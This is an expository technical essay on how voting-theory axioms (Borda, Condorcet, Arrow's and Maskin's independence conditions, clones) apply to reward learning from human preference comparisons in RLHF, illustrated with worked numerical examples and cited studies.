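A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, but the Borda count gives B 109 points and A 101. B has 39 first places and 31 second places, while A has 31 firsts and 39 seconds. Changing the points for each place would put A ahead of B only if a second place earned more than a first.

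No scoring rule, which awards fixed points for each position, is Condorcet consistent. Peter Fishburn proved in 1974 that for any number m ≥ 3 of candidates, there is a profile in which every scoring rule ranks at least m − 2 candidates above the Condorcet winner. Borda's rule guarantees that a Condorcet winner never comes last, and by Fishburn's result no scoring rule can guarantee a higher place.

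### Is it wrong to override the majority?

This dispute goes back to Borda and Condorcet and is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the mathematician Donald Saari and the philosopher Michael Dummett among those who favour electing the Borda winner, and Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among those who favour the Condorcet winner.

The argument for Borda's rule is that it favors broadly acceptable options. In the running example, R is the first or second choice of all five annotators, whereas B is the last choice of two. Choosing R over B gives three annotators their second choice instead of their first, but keeps the other two from getting their last choice.

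Saari argues for B without assuming that compromise is valuable. He divides the 81 voters into three groups. The first has 30 voters, ten for each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The second has three voters, one for each of the reverse rankings. The rankings in each of these groups are symmetric among the candidates, so he proposes that the votes should cancel out. Of the remaining 48 voters, 28 rank B, A, C and 20 rank A, B, C, which makes B the clear choice. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki later proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule cancels cycles in this way.

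Someone who prefers Condorcet's principle can reject the cancellation, because 20 of the 30 voters in the first group prefer A to B. Discarding the group removes this information and reverses the overall majority of 41 to 40 for A. The symmetry shows that the group as a whole favours no candidate, but not that its members are evenly divided on every pair.

The two sides also disagree about what a position in a ranking reveals. Borda's rule in effect treats the number of responses an annotator places between two others as a measure of how strongly that person prefers one to the other. This measure may be badly wrong. Suppose the three annotators who prefer B value B at 1, R at 0.9 and G at 0, while the other two value R at 1, G at 0.9 and B at 0. R's average value is 0.94 and B's is 0.60, so Borda's choice of R is a good one. Now suppose the first three value R at 0.1 instead, while the other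 two value R at 1, G at 0.95 and B at 0.9. The rankings have not changed, so Borda still chooses R, but B now averages 0.96 and R 0.46.

Halpern and colleagues report another classic criticism of Borda, that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. This is a concern for a chatbot, but Condorcet's principle often selects the same bland answer. Suppose 40 annotators prefer one firm answer to a moral question, 40 prefer the opposite answer, and both groups rank a non-committal reply second. If another 20 rank the non-committal reply first, it beats each firm answer by 60 to 40. Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule choose it, although only a fifth of the annotators rank it first. The criticism applies to Borda in particular only when the distinctive answer beats the bland one in a majority vote.

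The conflict may also be rarer in practice than the examples suggest. According to the encyclopedia, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found that plurality, Borda and Condorcet-consistent methods agreed perfectly on data from a variety of real elections. But elections usually have few candidates, so this is weak evidence about prompts with many sampled responses.

### What Condorcet consistency costs

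A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner cannot satisfy reinforcement. Young proved in 1975 that, among rules for choosing winners that treat all annotators equally and all responses equally, only scoring rules satisfy both reinforcement and continuity, the condition that a large enough group outweighs a small one. Without continuity, a rule may also use further scoring rules to break ties. The conflict follows because no scoring rule is Condorcet consistent.

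A direct proof, which the encyclopedia takes from Zwicker, needs only nine voters. Six form a cycle, in which two rank A > B > C, two rank B > C > A, and two rank C > A > B. The other three form a second group, in which one ranks A > B > C and two rank B > A > C, so B is that group's Condorcet winner. When the groups are combined, A beats both B and C by 5 to 4.

Suppose a Condorcet-consistent rule counted B among the winners in the group of six. Reinforcement would then make B the only winner overall, but the rule has to elect A. So B can't be a winner in the group of six. By symmetry, neither can A or C, so the group would have no winner. According to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024), with three candidates every Condorcet-consistent rule conflicts with reinforcement once there are at least eight voters, but some versions of maximin avoid the conflict with seven or fewer. Maximin judges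 each candidate by its worst pairwise result.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet-consistent rule also violates participation when there are four or more candidates, meaning that a voter can sometimes get a better result by not voting. With three candidates, some versions of maximin avoid this problem as well.

Reinforcement is attractive to a developer who merges data from several annotator pools, because a response that every pool chooses should also win in the merged data. A developer who thinks a majority should prevail on each prompt may not mind giving it up. Reinforcement and Condorcet's principle also conflict less when the output is a ranking. Zwicker notes that Kemeny's rule, which returns a ranking, satisfies Condorcet's principle and a weaker form of reinforcement.

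### When comparison counts differ

Borda's guarantees so far assume that the shares for all pairs are known. Noothigattu and colleagues instead study finite datasets in which some pairs may have more labels than others. One of their motivating cases is a project on kidney exchange, the matching of patients with donors. Freedman and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers which of two patients should receive a kidney, then fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's answers.

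They find that maximum-likelihood fitting satisfies two of the four axioms they test, monotonicity and a form of unanimity they call Pareto efficiency. Pareto efficiency requires that if y beats z more often than it loses to z, and has more wins and fewer losses than z against every other response, then y's fitted reward is at least as high as z's. Maximum-likelihood fitting satisfies this because, if z had the higher reward, swapping the two rewards would make the observed labels more probable.

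A simpler condition would require that y not rank below z if y has won every comparison between them. Noothigattu and colleagues reject it because of cases where y beats z 100 times, z beats x once and x beats y once. The condition would then force all three rewards to be equal, despite the 100 labels in favour of y over z.

The Bradley–Terry fit fails pairwise majority consistency. In an example from *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), X beats both Y and Z by 3 to 2, and Y beats Z by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is X, Y, Z, but the Bradley–Terry rewards are 0 for X, about 0.32 for Y and −1.26 for Z, so Y comes first. Y would still win if every pair had the same number of labels and the shares stayed the same, because Y's shares would add up to 1.31 and X's to 1.20. The counterexample therefore doesn't need unequal numbers of comparisons, although the paper describes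 it as relying on them.

Noothigattu and colleagues also sampled datasets with three alternatives, in which the majority preferences form a ranking and each majority's share is drawn uniformly between 50% and 100%. Bradley–Terry fitting contradicted the majority ranking in 16.6% of them. Suppose the majority ranking is X, Y, Z, and let u, v and w be the majority margins, as shares, of X over Y, X over Z and Y over Z. With equal comparison counts, Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking as Borda, so Y ranks above X when w > 2u + v, and Z ranks above Y when u > v + 2w. These events each have probability 1/12 and cannot both occur, so the exact rate is 1/6.

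Unequal label counts can make the fitted order override a majority when equal counts would not. Suppose X beats Y and Z in 60% of comparisons and Y beats Z in 75%. With 20 labels on each pair, X has 24 wins and Y has 23, so the fitted order is X, Y, Z. If the developer collects 80 labels on Y against Z and the shares stay the same, Y's fitted reward is about 0.05 above X's. The extra labels give that pair more weight in the fit, which reduces the error between Y and Z but increases the error between X and Y.

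The fourth axiom, separability, is reinforcement applied to pairs. If two datasets both rank X above Z, the merged data must also rank X above Z. This fails when the datasets cover different pairs. In one dataset, X beats Z by 6 to 4 and Z beats Y by 100 to 1. In the other, X again beats Z by 6 to 4, but Y beats X by 100 to 1. Each dataset ranks X above Z, but the merged data put Z far above Y and Y far above X, so Z ends up above X. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this result perfectly sensible because it follows the much stronger evidence.

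When every pair of responses has the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry fitting never violates separability, because it ranks responses by their total wins, and these add up when datasets are merged. The version that uses a normal curve violated separability on about 1.5% of random pairs of such datasets with three responses.

### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why RLHF works well in practice even though reward learning violates the majority axioms. Their explanation is based on how developers collect labels. They assume that every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, from one annotator. Different people may label different pairs, and the labels may form cycles.

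Every observed share is then 0 or 1, so the fitted reward follows Copeland's rule, as it does with majority labels. A Condorcet winner among m responses has m − 1 wins and every other response has at most m − 2, so the Condorcet winner ranks first. If the labels form a ranking, the numbers of wins run from m − 1 down to 0 in the same order. Xiao and colleagues use this to prove that reward learning satisfies both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. When one response has never lost, the result also requires a small penalty or something similar to keep the rewards finite.

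The assumption describes much real data fairly well. Labeling every pair twice would double the cost, and Xiao and colleagues point to OpenAI's account of showing annotators between four and nine responses and turning each person's ranking into pairs. But the majority in their theorem is a majority of the recorded labels, and with one label per pair, that is a single person's opinion.

In the running example, suppose a developer collects one label per pair, each from a different randomly chosen annotator. R always beats G, and it beats B with probability 0.4, so R wins both its comparisons 40% of the time. B wins both with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three rewards are equal. The theorem holds in all of these datasets, but R comes first more often than B, the response that most annotators prefer.

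If a single annotator ranks all three responses, the fitted reward returns that person's ranking, and B comes first 60% of the time. The theorem does not show that RLHF follows the majority of the population in either case. A reward model that shares parameters across prompts also pools labels from similar questions, which brings back intermediate shares and a result closer to Borda's. The theorem is therefore a weak explanation of why RLHF works.

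Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental", a product of limited budgets. When several people label each pair, they recommend fitting to majority labels, a method they call Copeland RLHF. It satisfies all three majority axioms and unanimity on complete rankings. Its main drawback is that it needs many annotators.

### Criteria for a distribution of answers

A language model gives a distribution of answers, so Xiao and colleagues argue that there is more to judge than which answer wins. If three of five annotators prefer one answer and two prefer another, a model that always gives the first answer ignores the minority. They propose three criteria for the model's answer probabilities instead.

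Preference matching requires the rule to return the distribution p if p(y)/(p(y) + p(z)) = P(y ≻ z) for every pair of responses. Such a distribution exists exactly when a Bradley–Terry model fits the shares perfectly. No such model fits the running example, so the criterion doesn't apply there. Preference equivalence requires equal probabilities for responses that play interchangeable roles in the profile, such as the three in a symmetric cycle. Reward learning satisfies both criteria if the model gives each response a probability proportional to e^r(y).

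It fails the third, group preference matching. For this property, we divide the annotators into groups whose preferences a Bradley–Terry model can represent, find the matching distribution for each group, and average these distributions in proportion to group size. If every annotator is in a separate group, each response's probability is its share of first places. In the running example, that gives B 60%, R 40% and G 0%, whereas the fitted rewards give B 38%, R 51% and G 11%.

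The result can depend on how we divide the annotators into groups, although Xiao and colleagues state that it does not. If one annotator ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, then as a single group they split every pair evenly, and each response gets a third. As two separate groups, they give A and C half each and B nothing. Putting every annotator in a separate group removes the ambiguity and matches the estimate that Xiao and colleagues suggest using in practice. But, as with plurality, this requires knowing each annotator's first choice, which pooled comparison labels do not show.

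## Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In the running example, two annotators rank R, G, B and three rank B, R, G. Borda's rule puts R ahead of B by 7 points to 6, but only because of where the annotators place G, a response that nobody ranks first. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is meant to rule out this kind of influence. The name refers to three different conditions, and a rule or a dataset can violate one without violating the others.

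### Three conditions with one name

- Arrow's condition, from the economist Kenneth Arrow, compares two profiles over the same responses. If every annotator orders y and z the same way in both profiles, the rule must also order y and z the same way in both.
- Removal stability compares two sets of responses. If a developer adds or removes a response and no annotator reorders the rest, the rule must not reorder the rest either.
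- Luce's condition, from the psychologist Duncan Luce, concerns the probabilities with which a person picks one option from a set. The ratio between the probabilities of picking y and z must not depend on what else is in the set.

Borda's rule fails Arrow's condition. Suppose the two annotators who rank R, G, B switch to R, B, G. All five still order R and B as they did before, and R keeps its 7 points, but B rises from 6 to 8 and takes the lead.

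The rule also fails removal stability, because without G, B beats R by 3 to 2. The two failures are closely related. After the switch, all five annotators rank G last, so G only adds one point per annotator to every other response. Removing G lowers R and B by 5 points each, from 7 and 8 to 2 and 3. Maskin uses the same fact when he represents a candidate who does not run as one every voter ranks last.

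For rules that return a ranking, removal stability is stronger than Arrow's condition. If removing every other response never changes the order of y and z, that order can depend only on how the annotators order those two, as Arrow's condition requires. The converse fails for a rule that copies Ann's ranking when there are three responses and Bob's when there are two. This rule satisfies Arrow's condition on each set, but removing one of three responses can reverse the order of the other two.

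Luce's condition is about choices, so a population can violate it before anyone applies a voting rule. If we offer the five annotators G and B, two pick G and three pick B. If we add R, the two who picked G pick R instead, and the ratio of G to B falls from 2:3 to 0:3, even though no annotator's ranking has changed.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked for a rule with four properties:

- It returns a ranking, possibly with ties, for every profile.
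- It satisfies unanimity.
- It has no dictator, meaning no single annotator whose strict preferences always prevail.
- It satisfies Arrow's condition.

He proved in the early 1950s that no rule has all four properties when there are three or more responses.

To see where the conflict comes from, suppose the rule must also treat all annotators alike and all responses alike. Under Arrow's condition, the order of two responses then depends only on how many annotators prefer each. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the rule ranked the majority's choice higher in each pair, A would be above B, B above C, and C above A, which is a cycle. Ranking the majority's choice lower would also give a cycle, so the rule must produce a tie when annotators split 2 to 1.

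Now suppose the rankings are A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C. Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, and two prefer B to C, so the rule must tie A with B and B with C, and therefore A with C. But all three annotators prefer A to C, so the rule violates unanimity. Arrow's full theorem shows that giving up equal treatment avoids this conflict only if the rule makes one annotator a dictator.

Arrow's theorem implies that every deterministic rule that ranks three or more responses, respects unanimity and has no dictator must violate Arrow's condition. Such rules, including Copeland and ranked pairs, must also violate removal stability, because removal stability implies that condition. Changing the loss function in reward learning would not avoid this, because a reward function assigns each response a number, and numbers always form a ranking. Majority voting on each pair respects unanimity,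 has no dictator and satisfies Arrow's condition, but its results can form a cycle, which no reward function can represent. The theorem does not apply to randomised rules such as maximal lotteries, because they return a probability distribution instead of a ranking.

Another way to avoid the problem is to limit the rankings that annotators may hold. If everyone ranks R, G, B or G, B, R or B, R, G, then everyone who prefers R to B has G in between, and everyone who prefers B to R ranks them next to each other. We can then work out the difference in points from how an annotator orders the two, so Borda's rule satisfies Arrow's condition. The running example used only these rankings until the switch to R, B, G. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) proves that, apart from trivial cases, Borda's rule satisfies Arrow's condition only on sets of rankings with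 a generalised form of this cyclic structure. A version of removal stability named after John Nash requires that at most two alternatives can ever be anyone's first choice. Developers can't realistically expect annotators to hold only rankings like these.

### What the sampler does to the order

In reward learning, the influence of other responses depends on how often the developer samples them. Using the Borda score with comparison distribution D, we can separate the contest between y and z from everything else:

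Borda(y) − Borda(z) = (D(y) + D(z)) × (P(y ≻ z) − 1/2) + Σ D(x) × (P(y ≻ x) − P(z ≻ x)),

where the sum runs over every response x other than y and z. The direct contest has weight D(y) + D(z), and third responses have all the remaining weight. With 100 equally likely responses, the direct contest counts for 2% and the third responses for 98%.

This explains why R leads in the running example only if G makes up more than a fifth of the samples. Let d be the probability of drawing G. The direct contest favours B, and comparisons with G favour R:

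Borda(R) − Borda(B) = −0.1(1 − d) + 0.4d = 0.5d − 0.1.

A response y ranks above z under every comparison distribution D only if y at least ties with z head-to-head and does at least as well as z against every other response. Otherwise, under some D, z ranks above y or ties with it.

A developer can cause such a reversal without meaning to. Suppose the base policy gives each response a probability of one third, and the developer trains it with a KL penalty of weight β = 1. With the rewards found earlier for equal sampling, the new policy gives G a probability of only about 11%. If the developer samples the next round of comparisons from this policy, B's Borda score exceeds R's by about 0.045, so the second reward model ranks B first, even though the five people's rankings haven't changed.

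Collecting more labels doesn't remove this dependence. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the error in Borda scores estimated from a finite sample of users. As the sample grows, the estimates approach a score that still contains the sampling weights. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) concludes that DPO's optimum also depends on how the developer samples alternative responses, even with infinite data and complete coverage.

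They give an example with two equally common types of user, whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The developer samples y₁ and y₂ equally often, and y₂ has the higher average reward however often y₃ is sampled. DPO ranks y₂ above y₁ when y₃ makes up 2% of the samples, but ranks y₁ above y₂ when y₃ makes up 4%. By the formula above, the ranking switches at about 3.7%. This small share is enough because y₁ and y₂ are almost tied head-to-head, with y₁ winning 49.8% of the time, and y₁ beats y₃ 57% of the time, compared with 52% for y₂.

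Shirali and colleagues also give an example in which Borda's rule violates removal stability. When y₁ and y₂ are the only responses, y₂ has the higher Borda score. Adding a third response that both types value at 2 puts y₁ ahead, with a score of about 0.62 against 0.55 for y₂. The two types then have the same rankings as the two groups in the running example, with y₁ as R, y₂ as B and the new response as G.

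A more realistic example uses a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda scores for the answers were computed from estimates of how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each one. With equal sampling, "not too likely" came first, but shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers put a different one first. The respondents never compared answers in pairs, so the result depends on a model of their preferences. It also doesn't show how often such reversals happen in RLHF datasets.

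### Maskin's weaker condition

Borda's rule violates Arrow's condition, but Maskin argues that the condition is too strong. He begins with the best justification for it, that it prevents spoilers. In his example, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Under plurality, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% who rank Rubio first moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win with 60%, even though no voter had changed their ranking of Kasich relative to Trump.

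The running example is different because G takes no first places away from B, and its position may be evidence of how strongly annotators feel. An annotator who ranks R, G, B places G between the other two, which suggests a larger gap between R and B than the ranking R, B, G does. A rule that satisfies Arrow's condition cannot use this evidence.

Maskin makes the point precise by imagining an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes the three alternatives in advance. The observer treats an annotator's three utilities as exchangeable, meaning that three given values, high, middle and low, are equally likely to be assigned to R, G and B in any order. If G lies between R and B, the gap between R and B is high minus low. If G lies below both, the gap is high minus middle, and if G lies above both, it is middle minus low. High minus low is the largest, so the expected gap is larger when G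 lies between R and B.

(Why not ask annotators how strongly they feel? Maskin's reply is that we can check a stated ranking by offering someone the choice, but he knows of no comparable test for strength of preference.)

His proposed replacement is modified IIA. Take two profiles and two responses, y and z, and suppose that every annotator

1. orders y and z the same way in both profiles, and
2. ranks the same number of other responses between y and z in both profiles.

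The collective order of y and z must then be the same in both profiles.

Borda's rule satisfies modified IIA because an annotator who ranks k responses between y and z gives the preferred one k + 1 more points than the other. Switching from R, G, B to R, B, G reduces the number of responses between R and B from 1 to 0, so modified IIA permits the reversal that Arrow's condition forbids. Modified IIA still rules out spoilers like Rubio. The 25% who move him from first to last never rank him between Kasich and Trump, so a rule that satisfies the condition must order Kasich and Trump the same way before and after the move. Plurality rule doesn't keep their order the same, and instant runoff fails on a similar example.

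Maskin's theorem says that Borda's rule is the only continuous ranking rule, defined for every profile, that satisfies modified IIA together with four other conditions:

- Anonymity and neutrality, as defined earlier.
- Positive responsiveness: if y rises relative to z in some rankings, y must not fall relative to z in the result, and a tie between them must break in y's favour.
- Ranking consistency: if several separate groups produce the same collective ranking without ties, its top response must also come first, alone, when the groups merge.

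Continuity means that if y ranks at least as high as z in a sequence of profiles that approach a limit, y also ranks at least as high as z in the limit. Maskin knows of no rule in practical use that violates ranking consistency, which is much weaker than the reinforcement condition in Young's theorem. He therefore sees modified IIA as the condition that separates Borda from other standard rules.

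A special case shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose annotators hold only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, with the best option first. If a third of the annotators hold each ranking, all three options must tie by anonymity and neutrality. ABC and CAB both place A directly above B, so by modified IIA we can move annotators between these two rankings without changing how A compares with B. A and B therefore tie whenever exactly a third of the annotators hold BCA. By positive responsiveness, A beats B if that share is smaller, and B beats A if it is larger. Borda gives the same result because each BCA ranking puts B two points ahead of A, while each of the others puts A one point ahead of B.

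Maskin assumes infinitely many voters, so that shares can vary continuously. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups with a new axiom that limits the effect of a small change in preferences. The conditions needed to single out Borda also depend on the number of responses. With three, ranking consistency is essential, as shown by the rules studied in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024), which satisfy modified IIA and other sensible conditions but are not Borda. With four or more, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) proves that modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality and unanimity are sufficient, even for finite groups. This theorem is more relevant to reward learning, which usually involves many possible responses.

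These results give a good reason to choose Borda only if modified IIA is the right way to weaken Arrow's condition. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens it differently, with a condition called Coherent IIA. Together with five other axioms, Coherent IIA singles out Split Cycle, a rule that discards the weakest majority in each cycle. The running example has no cycle, so Split Cycle follows the majority and puts B first. The choice between Split Cycle and Borda depends on whether rank gaps are evidence of intensity.

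### Do rank gaps measure intensity?

Independent sampling supports Maskin's premise. If one policy generates three responses independently, nothing distinguishes them before anyone reads them, so an annotator's utilities for them are exchangeable. If the annotator ranks one response between the other two, that is therefore evidence of a larger utility gap between those two, on average.

But exchangeability does not determine how much larger, as Maskin acknowledges. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best, middle and worst of three have expected values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. These are evenly spaced, as Borda points are, and R has the higher expected total in the running example. If utilities instead follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, in which high values are rare, the expected values are about 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. The gap between best and middle is then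 twice the gap between middle and worst, and R and B have exactly the same expected total. A more skewed distribution can give B the higher expected total.

In reward learning, the sampler also sets the size of the steps. An annotator who prefers y to z adds to y's lead

(D(y) + D(z))/2 + the probability of drawing a response that the annotator ranks between them.

This equals (1 + d)/2 for the two annotators who prefer R to B and (1 − d)/2 for the three who prefer B to R.

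| Probability of G | Weight of preferring R | Weight of preferring B | Ratio | Higher Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 1.25 | B |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | tie |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 | R |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | R |

Two people support R and three oppose it, so R leads only when the ratio is above 1.5. The annotators' feelings are the same in every row, but the measured intensity of one group relative to the other more than triples. Adding near-duplicates of G to the responses has the same effect as raising d.

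The weights measure distance in percentiles of the policy's output. An annotator may care a great deal about the difference between a correct and a dangerous drug dosage, but that difference counts for little if the policy rarely produces anything in between. Two mediocre answers may count as far apart only because the policy produces many other mediocre answers.

Maskin's theorem also doesn't cover reward learning when responses are sampled unequally. Some responses are then more probable than others, so the ranking of y and z depends on which responses lie between them, as well as how many. With four or more responses, a reward fitted to comparisons satisfies modified IIA only if D gives them all equal weight. Maskin's defence of Borda therefore applies to a fixed list of distinct responses that the developer compares equally often, but is much weaker for the responses a policy generates.

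### Luce's condition and larger choice sets

The Bradley–Terry model extends to choices among more than two responses by giving each response y a probability proportional to e^(r(y)). The ratio of the probabilities of y and z is then always e^(r(y) − r(z)), as Luce's condition requires. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that human preferences over text violate this condition because many texts are nearly equivalent. In their example, the responses "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at someone's favourite pet. If people are evenly split between dogs and cats, "dog" should get half the choices whether or not "feline" is included. A model that assigns all three responses equal rewards gives "dog" a probability of one half when the only alternative is "cat", but one third when "feline" is added.

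Assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives can make a reward model favour the less popular answer. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of message and 40% like another, and each choice set has two messages of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular messages split their support and get 30% each, while the less popular one gets 40%. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the less popular message higher by log(4/3), or about 0.29. With one message of each kind, the popular one leads by log(3/2), or about 0.41.

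Xu and colleagues prove that reward learning and DPO both fail in this way when the popular kind's share of the messages in mixed choice sets exceeds the share of people who prefer it. A base policy can cause this failure by often producing what most people want. For example, if it produces the popular kind 80% of the time and each set contains four messages, that kind fills about 66% of the places in mixed sets. This exceeds its 60% support, so with enough data the trained policy almost always produces the other kind.

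They also tested the effect on a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt was the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and was told to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. After training on 800 pairs with one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. After training on 800 sets with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. They report results for only one prompt and used simulated annotators, but the result matches the theory. When three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, each gets about 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

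Turning each choice into several pairwise comparisons, which Xu and colleagues suggest might be more robust, would not have fixed this dataset. When an annotator picks the GPT-3.5 answer, it beats three GPT-4 answers, but when an annotator picks a GPT-4 answer, the GPT-3.5 answer loses only once. The GPT-3.5 answer therefore averages 0.9 wins and 0.7 losses per set. Asking annotators to rank all four answers would solve the problem, because someone who prefers informative answers would place all three GPT-4 answers above the short GPT-3.5 one, and GPT-4 would win 70% of its comparisons with GPT-3.5.

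Ordinary pairwise data avoids this failure for reward learning and DPO. In the example with two kinds of message, the popular kind has a Borda score 0.1 higher than the other under every comparison distribution. But some methods, such as inclusive learning, fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning uses a message's log-probability as its reward and aims to produce each kind of answer in proportion to its support. From pairs split 60 to 40, it learns to make each popular message 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. If there are 10 popular messages and 100 unpopular ones, the popular kind gets only 15/115 of the total probability, or 13%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words to express has far more possible wordings than one that takes ten.

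## Independence of clones

In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman studied a special case of removal stability, in which the candidate who enters or leaves is similar to one already in the race. Oregon's 1934 election for governor, described in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025), shows how similar candidates can split the vote. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. Together the two received 182,442 votes, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677.

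Tideman's definition uses only the rankings. A set of responses are clones if no annotator ranks an outside response between two members of the set. (The set must have at least two members and leave out at least one response.) A rule for choosing winners satisfies independence of clones if, when we remove one member of such a set,

- some member of the set wins afterwards exactly when some member won before, and
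- each response outside the set wins afterwards exactly when it won before.

In the running example, two annotators rank R, G, B and three rank B, R, G. All five put R and G next to each other, so R and G are clones. Removing G changes Borda's choice from R to B, so the rule violates independence of clones. Clones usually hurt each other under plurality by splitting first-place votes, as the two Republicans did, but they can help each other under Borda's rule, as G helps R.

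Tideman's definition of clones does not depend on the content of the responses. R and G meet it even though all five annotators prefer R to G and the two texts may have nothing in common. In reward learning, the more pressing case is a response that paraphrases another.

### Near-copies in sampled text

Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model often concentrates its probability on a few kinds of answer. A dataset can then contain many versions of one answer, with the sentences reordered, the adjectives changed or the explanation lengthened. The number of versions depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses, as well as on what people like.

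*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured this repetition on 100 open-ended questions by comparing the responses' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Responses from one model to the same question typically had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum, even with sampling settings chosen for variety. The average similarity between responses from different models was 0.71 to 0.82.

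These figures overstate the repetition. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original study's baseline was pairs of answers to different questions, which share no topic or format and have a median similarity of about 0.11. A fairer baseline is pairs of answers that express different ideas to the same question. The original study's pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 only two to three times as often as pairs in this fairer baseline. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, though near-copies are still more common than they would be if every answer expressed a different idea.

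In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) analysed 2,581 profiles in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise their group's opinions. In 36.5% of the profiles, all five people ranked the same two statements next to each other, compared with an expected 17.3% for random rankings. Part of the excess arises because many groups agreed on almost the whole ranking, so neighbouring statements were clones whatever their content.

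### How copies change the order

Adding a copy of a response x raises every response y's sum of win shares by P(y ≻ x), so responses that often beat x gain on those that rarely do.

Procaccia and colleagues use this to build a counterexample with three types of annotator. Each type's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. In the table, a response with strength 100 beats one with strength 10 in 100 out of 110 comparisons.

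| Response | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| b | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| c | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Across the population, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. If we count a response's comparison with itself as 0.5, the totals are 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact duplicate of c raises a's total by 0.45, b's by 0.64 and c's by 0.50. The totals become 2.04 for a, 2.14 for b and 1.91 for each version of c, so b overtakes a. With five versions of c in the data, a falls to last place.

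The fitted reward follows these totals, so its highest-scoring response changes from a to b, even with an L2 penalty. This happens although no annotator has changed their mind and the duplicate adds no information about their preferences.

In the running example, adding paraphrases of B helps B itself if the developer compares all pairs equally often and the annotators are indifferent between the versions.

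| Versions of B | G's share of responses | Borda score of R | Borda score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.633 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.575 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 0.517 | 0.533 |

Three paraphrases cut G's share to one sixth, below the fifth that R needs to stay level, and put B ahead.

A single paraphrase is enough if every annotator finds it slightly worse than the original. The rankings are then R, G, B, B′ for two annotators and B, B′, R, G for three, and B beats R by 11 points to 9. B gains a point from all five annotators for ranking above B′, while R gains this point from only two.

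### When copying does no harm

Copies change the Borda scores in these examples because they increase the total share of comparisons that involve the copied answer. If the copies only split that answer's existing share, the scores stay the same.

To see this, let D be the comparison distribution before we add a copy c′ of c, and let D′ be the distribution afterwards. The response c contributes D(c) × P(y ≻ c) to the Borda score of y. Afterwards, c and c′ together contribute

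D′(c) × P(y ≻ c) + D′(c′) × P(y ≻ c′).

If c′ is an exact copy of c, then P(y ≻ c′) = P(y ≻ c) for every response y. If D′(c) + D′(c′) = D(c) and the other responses keep their probabilities, c and c′ together contribute as much to each response's score as c did alone. Every existing response therefore keeps its score, and c′ has the same score as c. The fitted rewards don't change either, because the original rewards, with r(c′) = r(c), still satisfy the win-rate equations.

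If the copy's win shares differ from those of c by at most ε, each existing score changes by at most D′(c′) × ε.

Independent sampling from a model can be harmless, but removing duplicates from the samples can let clones change the winner. Suppose a model gives R, G and B one third of its probability each, but expresses B in four ways, each with probability 1/12. If the developer compares raw samples, R leads B by 0.633 to 0.567. If the developer instead removes exact duplicates and compares all the distinct texts equally often, four of the six texts are versions of B, and B leads R by 0.533 to 0.517.

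With raw samples, Borda scores depend on how often the model produces B in total, but not on the number of wordings it uses.

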